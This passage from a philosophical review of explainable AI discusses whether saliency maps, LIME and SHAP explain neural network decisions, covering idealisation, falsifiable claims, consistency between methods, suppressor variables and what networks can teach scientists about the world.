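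Buijsman's verdict is slightly too strict about the numbers. A plain gradient gives a true rule that a small change in a pixel changes the output by the pixel's gradient value times the size of the change. This meets Woodward's minimum for explaining the network's numerical score. But the verdict is right about most heatmaps, because once software has dropped the signs and rescaled the colours, a viewer can no longer tell which way the output would move or how far. The doctor also asked about the diagnosis, not the score, and very small changes rarely turn "malignant" into "harmless" unless somebody chooses them for that purpose.

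Explanations also usually answer the question "why this rather than that?" Buijsman cites David Watson and Luciano Floridi, who developed a formal theory of explanation for XAI from the same standard. They point out that LIME and SHAP do not let users choose the alternative and often compare a prediction with the average output instead. Integrated gradients uses the baseline as the alternative, so a map with a black baseline helps explain why the network scored this photograph higher than a black square. The doctor wants to know why the network answered "malignant" rather than "harmless". A map of the difference between those two scores would fit that question better, and software can compute it by subtracting the map for "harmless" from the map for "malignant".

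### Sceptics and optimists

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Explanations in science must be true, and finding a true one requires access to the causes. Páez argued that deep networks block this access, because a person could examine the training data and every weight and still not understand a particular decision. Páez also mentioned the randomness in training, but this is a weak reason, because a trained network has fixed weights and normally gives the same answer to the same picture.

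Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue instead that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. On one classic account, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and initial conditions. If we replace one of the laws with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it, the deduction is longer but still valid. They make similar arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations. On this view, the weights and biases of the toy digit network, together with the 784 pixel values, already explain its ten outputs. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network counts as a law and point out that XAI researchers don't explain networks this way.

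The two sides are closer than they seem, because neither thinks a person could understand a network by following 79,400 multiplications. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be partial, approximate, or limited to a single case. A saliency map could be all three, which would make it part of an answer to the doctor's question, but only if it accurately summarised the calculation, which many maps don't do.

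Páez gives up on traditional explanations but thinks understanding can still come from representations that are not entirely true. In his example, someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the Earth is warming. But if they can't work out what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, they don't understand why it is warming. Similarly, the doctor may know from a map that the outline mattered without knowing what a smoother outline would have done.

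According to Páez, saliency maps and LIME provide only "functional" understanding, a grasp of which inputs go with which outputs. He prefers simpler models that approximate the network, such as decision trees and linear models, because he thinks they can provide "objectual" understanding, a grasp of how the network's parts work together. LIME itself approximates the network with a linear model, so this distinction is hard to maintain. But Páez's worry is sound, because seeing how a few changes affect the output gives a person a weak basis for predicting what the network will do under new conditions, such as with photographs from another clinic.

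Other philosophers think the answer depends on the user or on the problem. Erasmus and colleagues describe Carlos Zednik's view that different people need different knowledge of a system and get it through explanations. A map that shows an engineer which region to edit next could therefore be a useful partial explanation for the engineer but a poor one for the patient. They also discuss Maya Krishnan, who is sceptical of the whole debate and argues that the search for definitions of interpretability makes people overlook solutions that don't require more transparent networks. A hospital worried about errors could, for instance, run a clinical trial. This is a good point about safety, but it doesn't help a scientist whose aim is to understand.

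It also matters whether the doctor who asks "why" wants a reason or a cause. People often say that the outline was the network's reason for its answer. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that saying this creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on networks too much. A reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view, so it requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns. A map can at most contribute to a causal explanation of the output.

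### The rationalisation objection

A rationalisation is a plausible but false account of how a decision was made, invented afterwards. Several critics think that XAI methods produce only rationalisations. The best-known is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Her reasoning was that if a simple model agreed with the network on every input, nobody would need the network, so any simple model worth having as an explanation must sometimes disagree with it. She concluded that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand from the start.

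Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restated the objection as an argument:

1. XAI methods explain a network with a model that computes a different function.
2. That model is not perfectly accurate about the network.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, XAI explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

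Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists often gain understanding from models that they know to be false.

The argument fits LIME, which builds a second model, better than it fits many saliency maps. A plain gradient is the actual slope of the network's output, and the drops in an occlusion map are differences between the network's real outputs. Rationalisation begins when someone looks at the bright line around a mole and says that the network noticed the irregular border, as a dermatologist would. That interpretation could be wrong even if the map is accurate.

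### How a false model can explain

The ideal gas law is the standard example of a false model that explains:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law explains, for example, why squeezing a gas into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure. To derive it, physicists assume that the molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Such a deliberate distortion is called an idealisation. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

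P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

In the van der Waals equation, the constant b allows for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, this equation and the ideal gas law give pressures that differ by less than 0.5 per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. The ideal gas law therefore works well at low densities but badly at high ones, and physicists know roughly where it stops working.

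Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisation, which are also signs that a distortion is more than a mistake. Idealisation makes a model simple enough to understand. It can show which factors don't matter, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also leave out factors that do matter in order to isolate one pattern. For example, vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, and to show how such sharing could evolve, biologists model the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they make it easier to see how returning favours benefits bats in the long run.

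According to Fleisher, LIME has all three features. Its linear model is simple, and LIME greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference and ignores large changes to focus on small ones. Fleisher concludes that nothing in principle prevents people from gaining understanding from such methods, but he admits that good uses of them may be rare now, because the methods often disagree and people can design inputs that fool them.

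This is a convincing reply to the claim that XAI explanations can never help, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. The dark parts of a saliency map resemble the zero in the gas law, since both mark something as unimportant. But a plain gradient map can be dark over a feature that has saturated the network, and integrated gradients with a black baseline are always zero for black pixels, so a map can be dark where the network may depend on the input. Physicists can calculate when the attraction between molecules stops being negligible, whereas someone looking at a heatmap usually doesn't know when its dark regions are safe to ignore.

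### Sullivan's test

In her 2024 paper on LIME and SHAP, Sullivan proposed a way to tell good idealisations from bad ones. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Both models make false assumptions, but the one about roads affected the Dutch model's answer.

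Sullivan takes her standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens's minimalist view of idealisation. On this view, a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. The gas law meets this standard because physicists can add the interactions between molecules back in, term by term, and show that the added terms become negligible in a thin gas.

Sullivan considers several ways to turn this standard into a test. The simplest requires the explanation model to give the same output as the network for every input. LIME and SHAP do not meet this requirement, and even if they did, agreement about outputs would not show that they had found the right features. Another version, called elimination, applies to a single prediction:

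b(x without Y) = b(x), for every set Y of features that the method marks as irrelevant

We should be able to remove any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features without changing the network's decision. A weaker version requires only that the decision stay the same with at least some chosen probability.

Elimination is useful for saliency maps because it tests the dark regions. The mole in the earlier example has an irregular border and uneven colour, either of which is enough for the network to answer "malignant". Occlusion marks both features as irrelevant, but removing both changes the answer, so the map fails. A map that was bright everywhere would pass because it would mark nothing as irrelevant, but it would be useless, so the minimalist view also requires the smallest set of features that makes the difference.

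Sullivan did not know of any experiment that tests elimination directly. Insertion tests come fairly close, because if the network regains its confidence once the parts of a picture that are brightest on the map are restored, it probably did not need the parts still missing. For LIME and SHAP, she relies on indirect evidence. Researchers built classifiers for which both methods produced explanations that hid the most important feature, and others found that small changes to an input could greatly change an explanation. The first result shows that someone can deliberately build a model for which these methods give misleading explanations, as a company might do to hide bias. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which are not designed to deceive. Sullivan's conclusion that there is a considerable risk of failure is therefore reasonable, but she did not show that most explanations from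 these methods fail.

Fleisher and Sullivan also apply different standards. The bat model leaves out chance events in small populations, even though they affect how traits spread. Fleisher counts this as a benefit because it isolates a pattern of interest, but a strict minimalist would object to distorting something that makes a difference. A map could therefore meet Fleisher's standard but fail Sullivan's. Sullivan's standard seems more appropriate for the doctor's question, because the doctor wants to know what produced this answer. A map that left out half of what produced it would be misleading, even if it showed the rest clearly.

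Sullivan suggests two remedies. One is to use several methods together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds, each of which captures something the other misses. Each method could then meet a lower standard. This also gives some protection against deception, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. But someone would have to decide how to combine conflicting results, and Sullivan warns that several explanations at once can confuse users, so this remedy may suit only engineers checking a model. The other remedy is to develop a new theory of idealisation for XAI. Scientists usually idealise to get from particular cases to general patterns, while many XAI methods distort a network's general behaviour to describe a single case. Sullivan wonders whether this is a new practice, which she calls "hasty generalization",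 and insists that researchers would have to justify it, not just name it.

Her test also applies to her own earlier argument. In 2022 she thought saliency maps were enough for high-level knowledge even though they hide some dependencies. By her 2024 standard, hiding a dependency is harmless only if it makes no difference to the answer, and researchers need to test whether it does. Her 2024 paper mentions saliency maps as a kind of feature-importance method but does not evaluate them, so she neither withdraws the earlier claim nor provides the missing evidence for it. She allows that the weaker, probabilistic test may be suitable for finding faults in a model. This fits the experiments on proxies, in which maps were most useful for suggesting faults to investigate.

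### Making a claim that could be false

Sullivan's test requires a definite claim about what doesn't matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability research often makes no definite claims. They think attractive pictures make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate, and they advise researchers to be most suspicious of the results that feel most intuitive.

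They use the bell curve to show that intuitions from one or two dimensions can be quite wrong for images. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre. But if each of the 784 pixels in a small picture takes a random value from the same bell curve, almost every picture lies about 28 standard deviations (the square root of 784) from the centre.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a vague hypothesis, using the example of neurons that respond to particular features. "Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function" is too vague to test. "We should find such neurons" is testable, but finding them would not show that they matter. A better hypothesis is that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The best version predicts that switching off neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for neurons that respond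 more strongly to curves. It also states what should happen if the network instead relies on patterns spread across many neurons.

We can improve a claim about a saliency map in the same way. "The network looks at the border" is too vague to test. "The map is brighter over the border than elsewhere" is testable, but an edge detector might pass the same test. "Smoothing the border lowers the score for 'malignant'" is a testable claim about the network itself. We can do better still by predicting that more smoothing will lower the score further, and that recolouring the same pixels without changing the outline will have little effect. This prediction is also the kind of rule Buijsman asks for. Few published claims about maps meet this standard, as Atrey and colleagues found for game-playing networks.

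Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to test whether explanations help people. They cite an experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures.

### When agreement between methods is evidence

Schuster and Boge propose consistency as another check. They require that each method be consistent on its own before anyone compares it with others. Let z be an input together with the network's output, and E(z) the explanation that a method gives for it. With d′ as a measure of distance between cases and d as a measure of distance between explanations, the requirements are

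d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. How similar or different they must be depends on the context. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second requirement, since two very different photographs may warrant the same explanation.

Some methods fail the first requirement. Suppose one network computes f(x) = x and another computes g(x) = x − 10. If we add 10 to every input of the second network, the two always give the same output. For example, when the first network's input is 2 and the second's is 12, both outputs are 2 and both gradients are 1. But gradient times input gives a score of 2 for the first network and 12 for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same scores, and it gives 2 for both only if we also move the second network's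 baseline to 10.

For the second requirement, Schuster and Boge cite a case from Rudin in which the maps for two completely different predictions about the same image were very similar. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with random weights as evidence that most saliency maps fail. This overstates the result, since maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change substantially when the weights were randomized.

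Once the individual methods have passed, Schuster and Boge compare them:

d(E₁(z), φ(E₂(z))) < ε

E₁ and E₂ are explanations from two methods, and φ converts one into a form that we can compare with the other. The explanations should match when they are of the same case but not when they are of very different cases, because explanations that always match may do so for the wrong reason. The two methods must also have the same goal. The plain gradient and integrated gradients, for example, have different goals.

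These formulas can misjudge how far apart two explanations are. If a mole moves from one corner of a photograph to another, the bright pixels move with it, so the two maps look very different when compared pixel by pixel, even though the explanation is still that the mole's outline is irregular. Two maps could also have the same bright pixels when one network relies on outline and the other on colour. Researchers therefore have to work out which features the bright pixels stand for before they can compare explanations.

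Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that each method highlights the border for 90 per cent of networks that use it and 20 per cent of networks that don't, and that we start with even odds that a network uses it. If one method highlights the border, the probability that the network uses it rises to 82 per cent. If both do, and they make their mistakes independently, it rises to 95 per cent. But if both make the same mistakes, perhaps because both tend to trace edges, it stays at 82 per cent after the second map.

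Shared mistakes are common because many methods share parts of their calculations. Several versions of LRP and related methods discard negative contributions and so lose the same information from the last layers. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on a language model, several attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects of the features.

Methods can also share a flaw because of how researchers chose them. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the original justifications for four methods. The plain gradient rests on calculus alone, while the inventors of Grad-CAM emphasised how well it locates objects. The inventors of LRP defined an explanation as a set of scores that add up to roughly the output, and supported the method mostly by showing how good its maps look. Integrated gradients explain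 an input only in relation to a reference point. The paper sorts the methods into philosophical schools, which is a stretch, since using integrated gradients doesn't commit an engineer to postmodernism. But the comparison reveals a practical problem, because if researchers keep methods whose maps look sensible to people and drop the rest, the surviving methods will tend to agree on what people expect to see, whatever the network relies on.

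Agreement is more persuasive when the methods have little in common. For example, DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps and generative networks pointed to some of the same proxies for COVID-19. Researchers can also plant a cue and check whether a method finds it, or edit a picture and observe the network's response. Schuster and Boge are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. They accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, and that nobody has yet measured how closely consistency correlates with correctness.

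### What turns a map into an explanation

The doctor's heatmap could become part of an explanation if the hospital added information it leaves out, such as how editing the photograph changes the network's score. Suppose the score for "malignant" was 0.9, and smoothing the mole's outline halfway lowered it to 0.5, while smoothing it completely lowered it to 0.1. Suppose also that recolouring the mole, blurring the surrounding skin, or doing both barely changed the score. The hospital could then tell the doctor that the network classified the mole as malignant rather than harmless because its outline was irregular, and would have classified the same mole as harmless if its outline had been smooth.

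This answer gives an alternative, describes a feature in words, and includes a rule that correctly predicts several altered cases. It also passes a version of Sullivan's elimination test, because the hospital changed the features it considered irrelevant, both separately and together. If the hospital has repeated the edits on many photographs, it can also say how widely the rule holds, which might be only for pale skin and one type of camera. Even then, the rule describes how the network responds to outlines and may not show how its layers detect them.

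The map only suggested which part of the picture to edit. Its scores could be more useful if the hospital kept their signs and scale, stated the baseline, and checked that the scores predicted the results of the edits. A scientist could then use the map of a similar photograph as a partial explanation without repeating every experiment. Without such checks, the doctor can learn from the bright line only which pixels received high scores.

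## From understanding the network to understanding the world

Suppose further experiments confirm that the mole network relies on irregular outlines, and the hospital can predict how smoothing an outline changes the score. The hospital has then learned something about the network, but a dermatologist also wants to know why some moles are dangerous, and editing photographs reveals nothing about skin cells. Sullivan argues that modest knowledge of the network is enough for this if good outside evidence connects the network to the disease. Räz and Beisbart reply that ignorance about the network is itself an obstacle, at least for anyone who wants explanations.

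### Factorials and segregated neighbourhoods

An analogy with factorials supports Sullivan's view. A program can compute the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040) recursively, as 7 times the factorial of 6, which is 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1. It can also work iteratively, by keeping a running product: 7, 42, 210, 840, 2,520, 5,040. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which method the program uses, because both give the same answers and the choice has nothing to do with the climate.

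In Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin sit on a board. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise it moves to the nearest free square. By the time the coins stop moving, the board is segregated. The model shows that fairly mild preferences could divide a city even without institutional racism. To see this, nobody needs to know how a particular coin moved, or whether a person or a computer moved it. But the model only shows how segregation could happen, and a closer look at the coins would not reveal whether real cities became segregated this way. According to Sullivan, the model began to help explain real cities when researchers found some evidence, years later, that such preferences affect where people move.

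Räz and Beisbart accept that Schelling's model needed this evidence, but they deny that a neural network is like either example. A factorial has a short definition that fixes the right output for every input. For handwritten digits, a person might claim to know either of two functions, and neither has such a definition. One is the correct classification of every possible picture. People know it only for the pictures they have looked at, out of the 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white ones. Most of these are meaningless speckle, but those that show digits are still too many to check, and nobody can say exactly which ones they are.

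The other candidate is the function that the trained network computes. Its only complete description is the network itself, with all its weights. Schelling chose his rule in advance and could state it in a sentence, so he could work out roughly what would happen if he changed the 30 per cent to 50. Someone who has trained a network can't do this, because training produced the rule.

Sullivan thinks that knowing an algorithm's task is often enough. This helps with factorials, where knowing the task means knowing the function. "Find the malignant moles" is also a clear task, but it leaves open what malignant moles look like, which is part of what the dermatologist hoped to learn.

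### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan's main example is "deep patient", the network that predicts disease from medical records. She reports that its makers trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients. It was 15 per cent more accurate than competing models, and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Sullivan thinks the network explains how it is possible to predict so many diseases from past records. It doesn't explain why a patient falls ill, which she attributes to a lack of outside evidence about the patterns it found.

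She compares it with two other networks she considers equally opaque. One is the mole classifier, which has strong outside evidence to support it. The other guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan disagrees, partly because the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

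Sullivan concludes that opacity doesn't limit understanding, because the three networks are equally opaque but help us understand the world to different degrees. Räz and Beisbart point out that this doesn't follow. A gardener who gives three plants the same amount of water but different amounts of light can learn that light matters, but can't conclude that water doesn't matter. To test whether opacity matters, we would need to compare networks that have equally good outside evidence but that we understand to different degrees.

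The face network is also an awkward example for Sullivan, because her objection to the hormone theory depends on knowing that the network used grooming and poses. Someone who knew only the network's accuracy would have had much less reason to reject its makers' conclusion.

Räz and Beisbart also question what "deep patient" explains. A how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would describe something that could cause it. Showing that a computer can predict schizophrenia from medical records doesn't identify a possible cause. Räz and Beisbart accept that the network can add to objectual understanding by suggesting correlations worth studying, but they think this makes Sullivan's conclusion much less surprising.

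### Why networks succeed on new pictures

Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on pictures they were not trained on. They rely on a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who shuffled the labels of standard training sets and found that networks could still learn the shuffled labels almost perfectly, so the networks had the capacity to memorise their training pictures. Yet networks of the same design, when trained with the correct labels, also did well on new pictures.

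A simple guarantee from statistics shows why this is puzzling. If the training pictures and the new pictures are random samples from the same source, then with 95 per cent confidence

error on new pictures ≤ error on training pictures + √[ (b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n ]

Here n is the number of training pictures and b is the number of bits needed to write down the network, in a code chosen before training. For the toy digit network, with 79,400 weights at 32 bits each and 60,000 training pictures, b is about 2.5 million and the last term is 3.8. This guarantees only that the error rate on new pictures is at most 380 percentage points higher than on the training pictures, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The guarantee would be the same for a network that had memorised shuffled labels, because that network has just as many weights.

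Theorists understand more than they did in 2017. If a trained network can be compressed to 4,000 bits with little loss of accuracy, the last term falls to 0.15, and researchers have used compression to get meaningful guarantees for some real networks. But this doesn't explain why ordinary training so often finds networks that compress well. As of 2026, there are several partial answers but no agreed general theory, so Räz and Beisbart's premise is still reasonable.

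This ignorance may matter less than Räz and Beisbart think. A modeller doesn't need a theory to know that a network generalises to pictures from the same source. With 10,000 test pictures, a similar calculation guarantees that the error rate on new ones is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the test result. Räz and Beisbart want a theory because a network might succeed for the wrong reasons, and they suggest that a network with a proven guarantee would probably not rely on spurious correlations. However, guarantees like the one above assume that new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. A mole network that relied on rulers could satisfy such a guarantee as long as doctors kept using their rulers in the same way. To rule out proxies, modellers need to know which features the network uses, and a general theory of generalisation might not identify those features.

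### Whether the remaining problem lies outside the network

Räz and Beisbart argue that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is part of understanding the network. They are replying to the objection that reliance on a proxy is a problem with the link between the network and the world, and so falls under Sullivan's link uncertainty. They conclude that link uncertainty and understanding of the model cannot be separated. We usually learn something about the model from evidence about the link, and with some background knowledge of the subject, learning more about the model can reduce link uncertainty.

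Tamir and Shech pressed Sullivan on a similar point. They distinguished trivial details, such as whether a mapmaker uses red or blue ink, from features that matter to the model's subject, such as how the stations on a subway map connect. Sullivan replied that whether a detail matters depends on what someone wants to understand. A network's programming language is irrelevant to understanding skin cancer, but relevant to an engineer who wants to know why the hospital's software keeps crashing. She argued that in actual cases modellers generally know enough about a network's high-level decisions that "the real epistemic problem of opacity becomes an external problem". They should then look for outside evidence and compare the network with other models.

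Tamir and Shech also proposed that we use a network to understand how the features in its data are related, and that we shouldn't expect it to supply causes as well. Sullivan sees those relations only as a means to an explanation, which the network suggests and outside research has to justify. All three agree that a network can't establish causes by itself.

One of Sullivan's examples shows why it is hard to treat the problem as lying entirely outside the network. Medical researchers built an accurate network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. The correlation was real, because hospitals already treated these patients differently. But a doctor who used the network to plan treatment could have withheld the care that kept them alive. Sullivan classes this as a failure to represent what the researchers were interested in. That is a fair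 description, but the researchers could discover the failure only by learning how the network used asthma in its predictions, since its accuracy would not have revealed it.

Sullivan partly concedes this. She writes that feature importance becomes more relevant when a modeller decides how to reduce link uncertainty, and that a central question is which aspects of a model's workings someone must know in a particular case. This is close to Räz and Beisbart's position. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether modellers usually know these things already. The evidence on saliency maps suggests that modellers often don't know them without further experiments.

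### A faithful map that misleads about the world

Even a correct map of the features a network uses can give a false impression of the disease. Suppose a mole's pigment is the only sign of cancer, and let z be 1 for a malignant mole and −1 for a harmless one. The lighting, d, varies from photograph to photograph and has nothing to do with cancer. The camera records two numbers, one for the mole and one for the healthy skin beside it:

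x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The number for the mole mixes pigment with lighting, while the number for the skin depends on the lighting alone. The best predictor of cancer subtracts one from the other:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = z

If d follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a network that uses only the mole is right 84 per cent of the time. A network that uses only the skin is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and one that uses both is always right.

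For a malignant mole with d = 3, the inputs are (4, 3) and the output is 1. The plain gradient is (1, −1). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give (4, −3). These maps correctly show that the network uses the skin. But a dermatologist who took them as information about cancer might wrongly conclude that malignant moles alter the skin around them.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction by cancelling out irrelevant variation in another feature, as when the network in the earlier example subtracted the watermark. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model will use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual.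 Many attribution methods will then mark age as important.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more general case in which both features contain noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

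w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and s₁ twice as large as s₂, the uninformative feature gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative one.

Tests of faithfulness don't detect this problem, because the map is faithful. In the mole example, the full predictor makes no errors. Setting the skin's weight to zero raises the average squared error to 1, and setting the mole's weight to zero raises it to 2. A deletion test would confirm that both features matter, and Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their general case. Editing photographs would also confirm that the skin matters, since darkening it changes the network's answer, even though it doesn't affect whether the patient has cancer.

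For linear models, researchers can solve this problem by calculating how each feature varies with the model's output across the whole data set, instead of using the weights. In the mole example, the covariances are 1 for the mole and 0 for the skin, so the suppressor gets no importance. This works because the calculation uses the data as well as the model, whereas most attribution methods don't account for how the features are related in the data. For photographs, it would have the same problem as averaging maps, because moles appear in different positions.

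Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This is a sensible safeguard against suppressors, but too strict as a general rule. Suppose a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Half the people with the first variant have the disease, and so do half the people without it. The same is true of the second variant. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so a method that followed the rule would mark neither as important, even though together they determine who has the disease.

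*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "important". A feature can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it is statistically related to the outcome. Saliency maps measure the first kind of importance, but scientists who use them to learn about a disease usually need the second.

### Whether a network contains an explanation

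Beisbart asks what a scientist would need to explain a phenomenon with a network. He begins with what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist trains a network, runs it once, and learns that something is the case. His example is a group of 32 networks that forecast four weather variables across the globe almost as well as one of the best conventional models, although their makers used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. If the networks correctly forecast a thunderstorm, does the scientist understand why it occurs?

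Under Beisbart's conditions, the scientist needs a correct explanation, must accept it with good reason, and must be able to reason with it. The only candidate is the inference that the network makes:

1. The weather at the earlier time was as the input describes.
2. Later weather depends on earlier weather in the way the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore, the later weather will be as the output describes.

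The network's good record is a reason to accept the second premise, but as it stands, that premise doesn't describe a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation also makes an inference, but its premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern moving fluids, because its programmers put them there. The network may have learned something equivalent, but scientists can't tell, or use it in their own reasoning, unless they can describe what the network does in terms of air and heat.

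In one case, Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network they had trained on the movements of the planets. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's other laws.

This also limits what link uncertainty can account for. Even if excellent evidence showed that the weather networks track real correlations, making the link very secure in one sense, a scientist would still not know whether the networks contain anything that explains a thunderstorm. Beisbart therefore treats this problem as independent of link uncertainty. If a network does contain a possible explanation, scientists must still ask whether it is the actual one, and he finds Sullivan's definition unclear about whether link uncertainty includes that question.

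He is more optimistic about scientists who run a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to reproduce changes in the Earth's temperature. It reproduced the observed warming when they included the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions, but not when they left it out. If the model is accurate, this supports the conclusion that the emissions partly caused the warming. The inference also requires that a change in the input doesn't stand in for a change in some other cause that the model omits. In the mole example, darkening x₂ changes the network's answer, so the same inference would lead us to conclude wrongly that the skin is a cause of cancer.

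This part of Beisbart's argument favours Sullivan, because a scientist can use the method without knowing how the model works internally. However, the method requires substantial knowledge of the phenomenon and yields one causal factor, which is far from a full explanation. For "deep patient", Beisbart says researchers would at least need to know which parts of a patient's record led to the prediction. Attribution methods are designed to answer this kind of question.

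### Why reliability and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin argue that these problems would remain however accurate the network and however faithful the map. Researchers check a model's predictions for reliability and its explanation for faithfulness, but neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so passing both doesn't show that they work alike.

They illustrate this with three cases. The COVID-19 networks that relied on side markers are the easiest case, because they failed on X-rays from other hospitals. A harder case is a proxy that holds everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that uses the patient's position will then give the same answers on all the available X-rays as one that uses signs of disease in the lungs, so collecting more X-rays can't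 reveal which of the two a network uses.

One sick patient who lay like a healthy person would settle the matter. If researchers never find such a patient, they have to add signs of disease to an X-ray without changing the patient's position, or find a ward where every patient lies the same way. Both require some prior knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals work. A saliency map could still help by showing that the network uses the patient's position, but someone would have to know that position is not a sign of disease.

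In the last case, the model uses no proxies and its output matches the phenomenon for every possible input, but it could still produce that output in a different way. As in Sullivan's factorial example, a natural process might work recursively while a network gets the same results iteratively. A perfectly faithful account of the network's steps would then be false of the process. This difference was harmless for Sullivan's climate scientist, who only needed the numbers, but it is central for a scientist who wants to know how the process works.

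Oh and Jin also consider a network that researchers built to share the known causal structure of the phenomenon. They argue that the researchers supplied this structure and did not learn it from the network. Beisbart makes the same point about Newton's laws.

Their conclusion is right about mechanisms, but it goes too far in including what they call counterfactual organisation, meaning how the outcome would differ if something else were different. Suppose a network takes the doses of two drugs and correctly predicts the outcome for every combination. A doctor could use it to find out what would happen at a different dose. By Woodward's standard, a rule drawn from these predictions would explain something, even if nobody knew how the drugs worked. The doctor would still need outside evidence that the network was right about doses nobody had tried.

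Explanations of networks can still be useful to science. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares them with the explanations of human experts, who often make good decisions but give inaccurate accounts of how they made them. Oh argues that scientists can still learn from such accounts if they state their limits and test them. Oh and Jin's later paper is compatible with this, since it allows that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can provide a hypothesis about the world, but only when scientists bring in other theory or evidence. Sullivan also requires outside evidence, so she could accept most of Oh and Jin's argument. Their argument counts against her view only if scientists can gather the right evidence without knowing which features to investigate.

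### Testing what a map suggests

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) describe how explanations of a model can contribute to research. They agree with Räz and Beisbart that outside evidence alone is not enough. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is closely connected to a great deal of experimental data, but it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do. However, they think scientists need to know only which features a network has picked up, not how it works in general. In particle physics, for example, researchers gave a network extra physical quantities and its performance hardly improved. When they removed all information about those quantities from the data, its performance collapsed. The network had evidently been computing the quantities already, and the researchers learned this without finding out how it did so.

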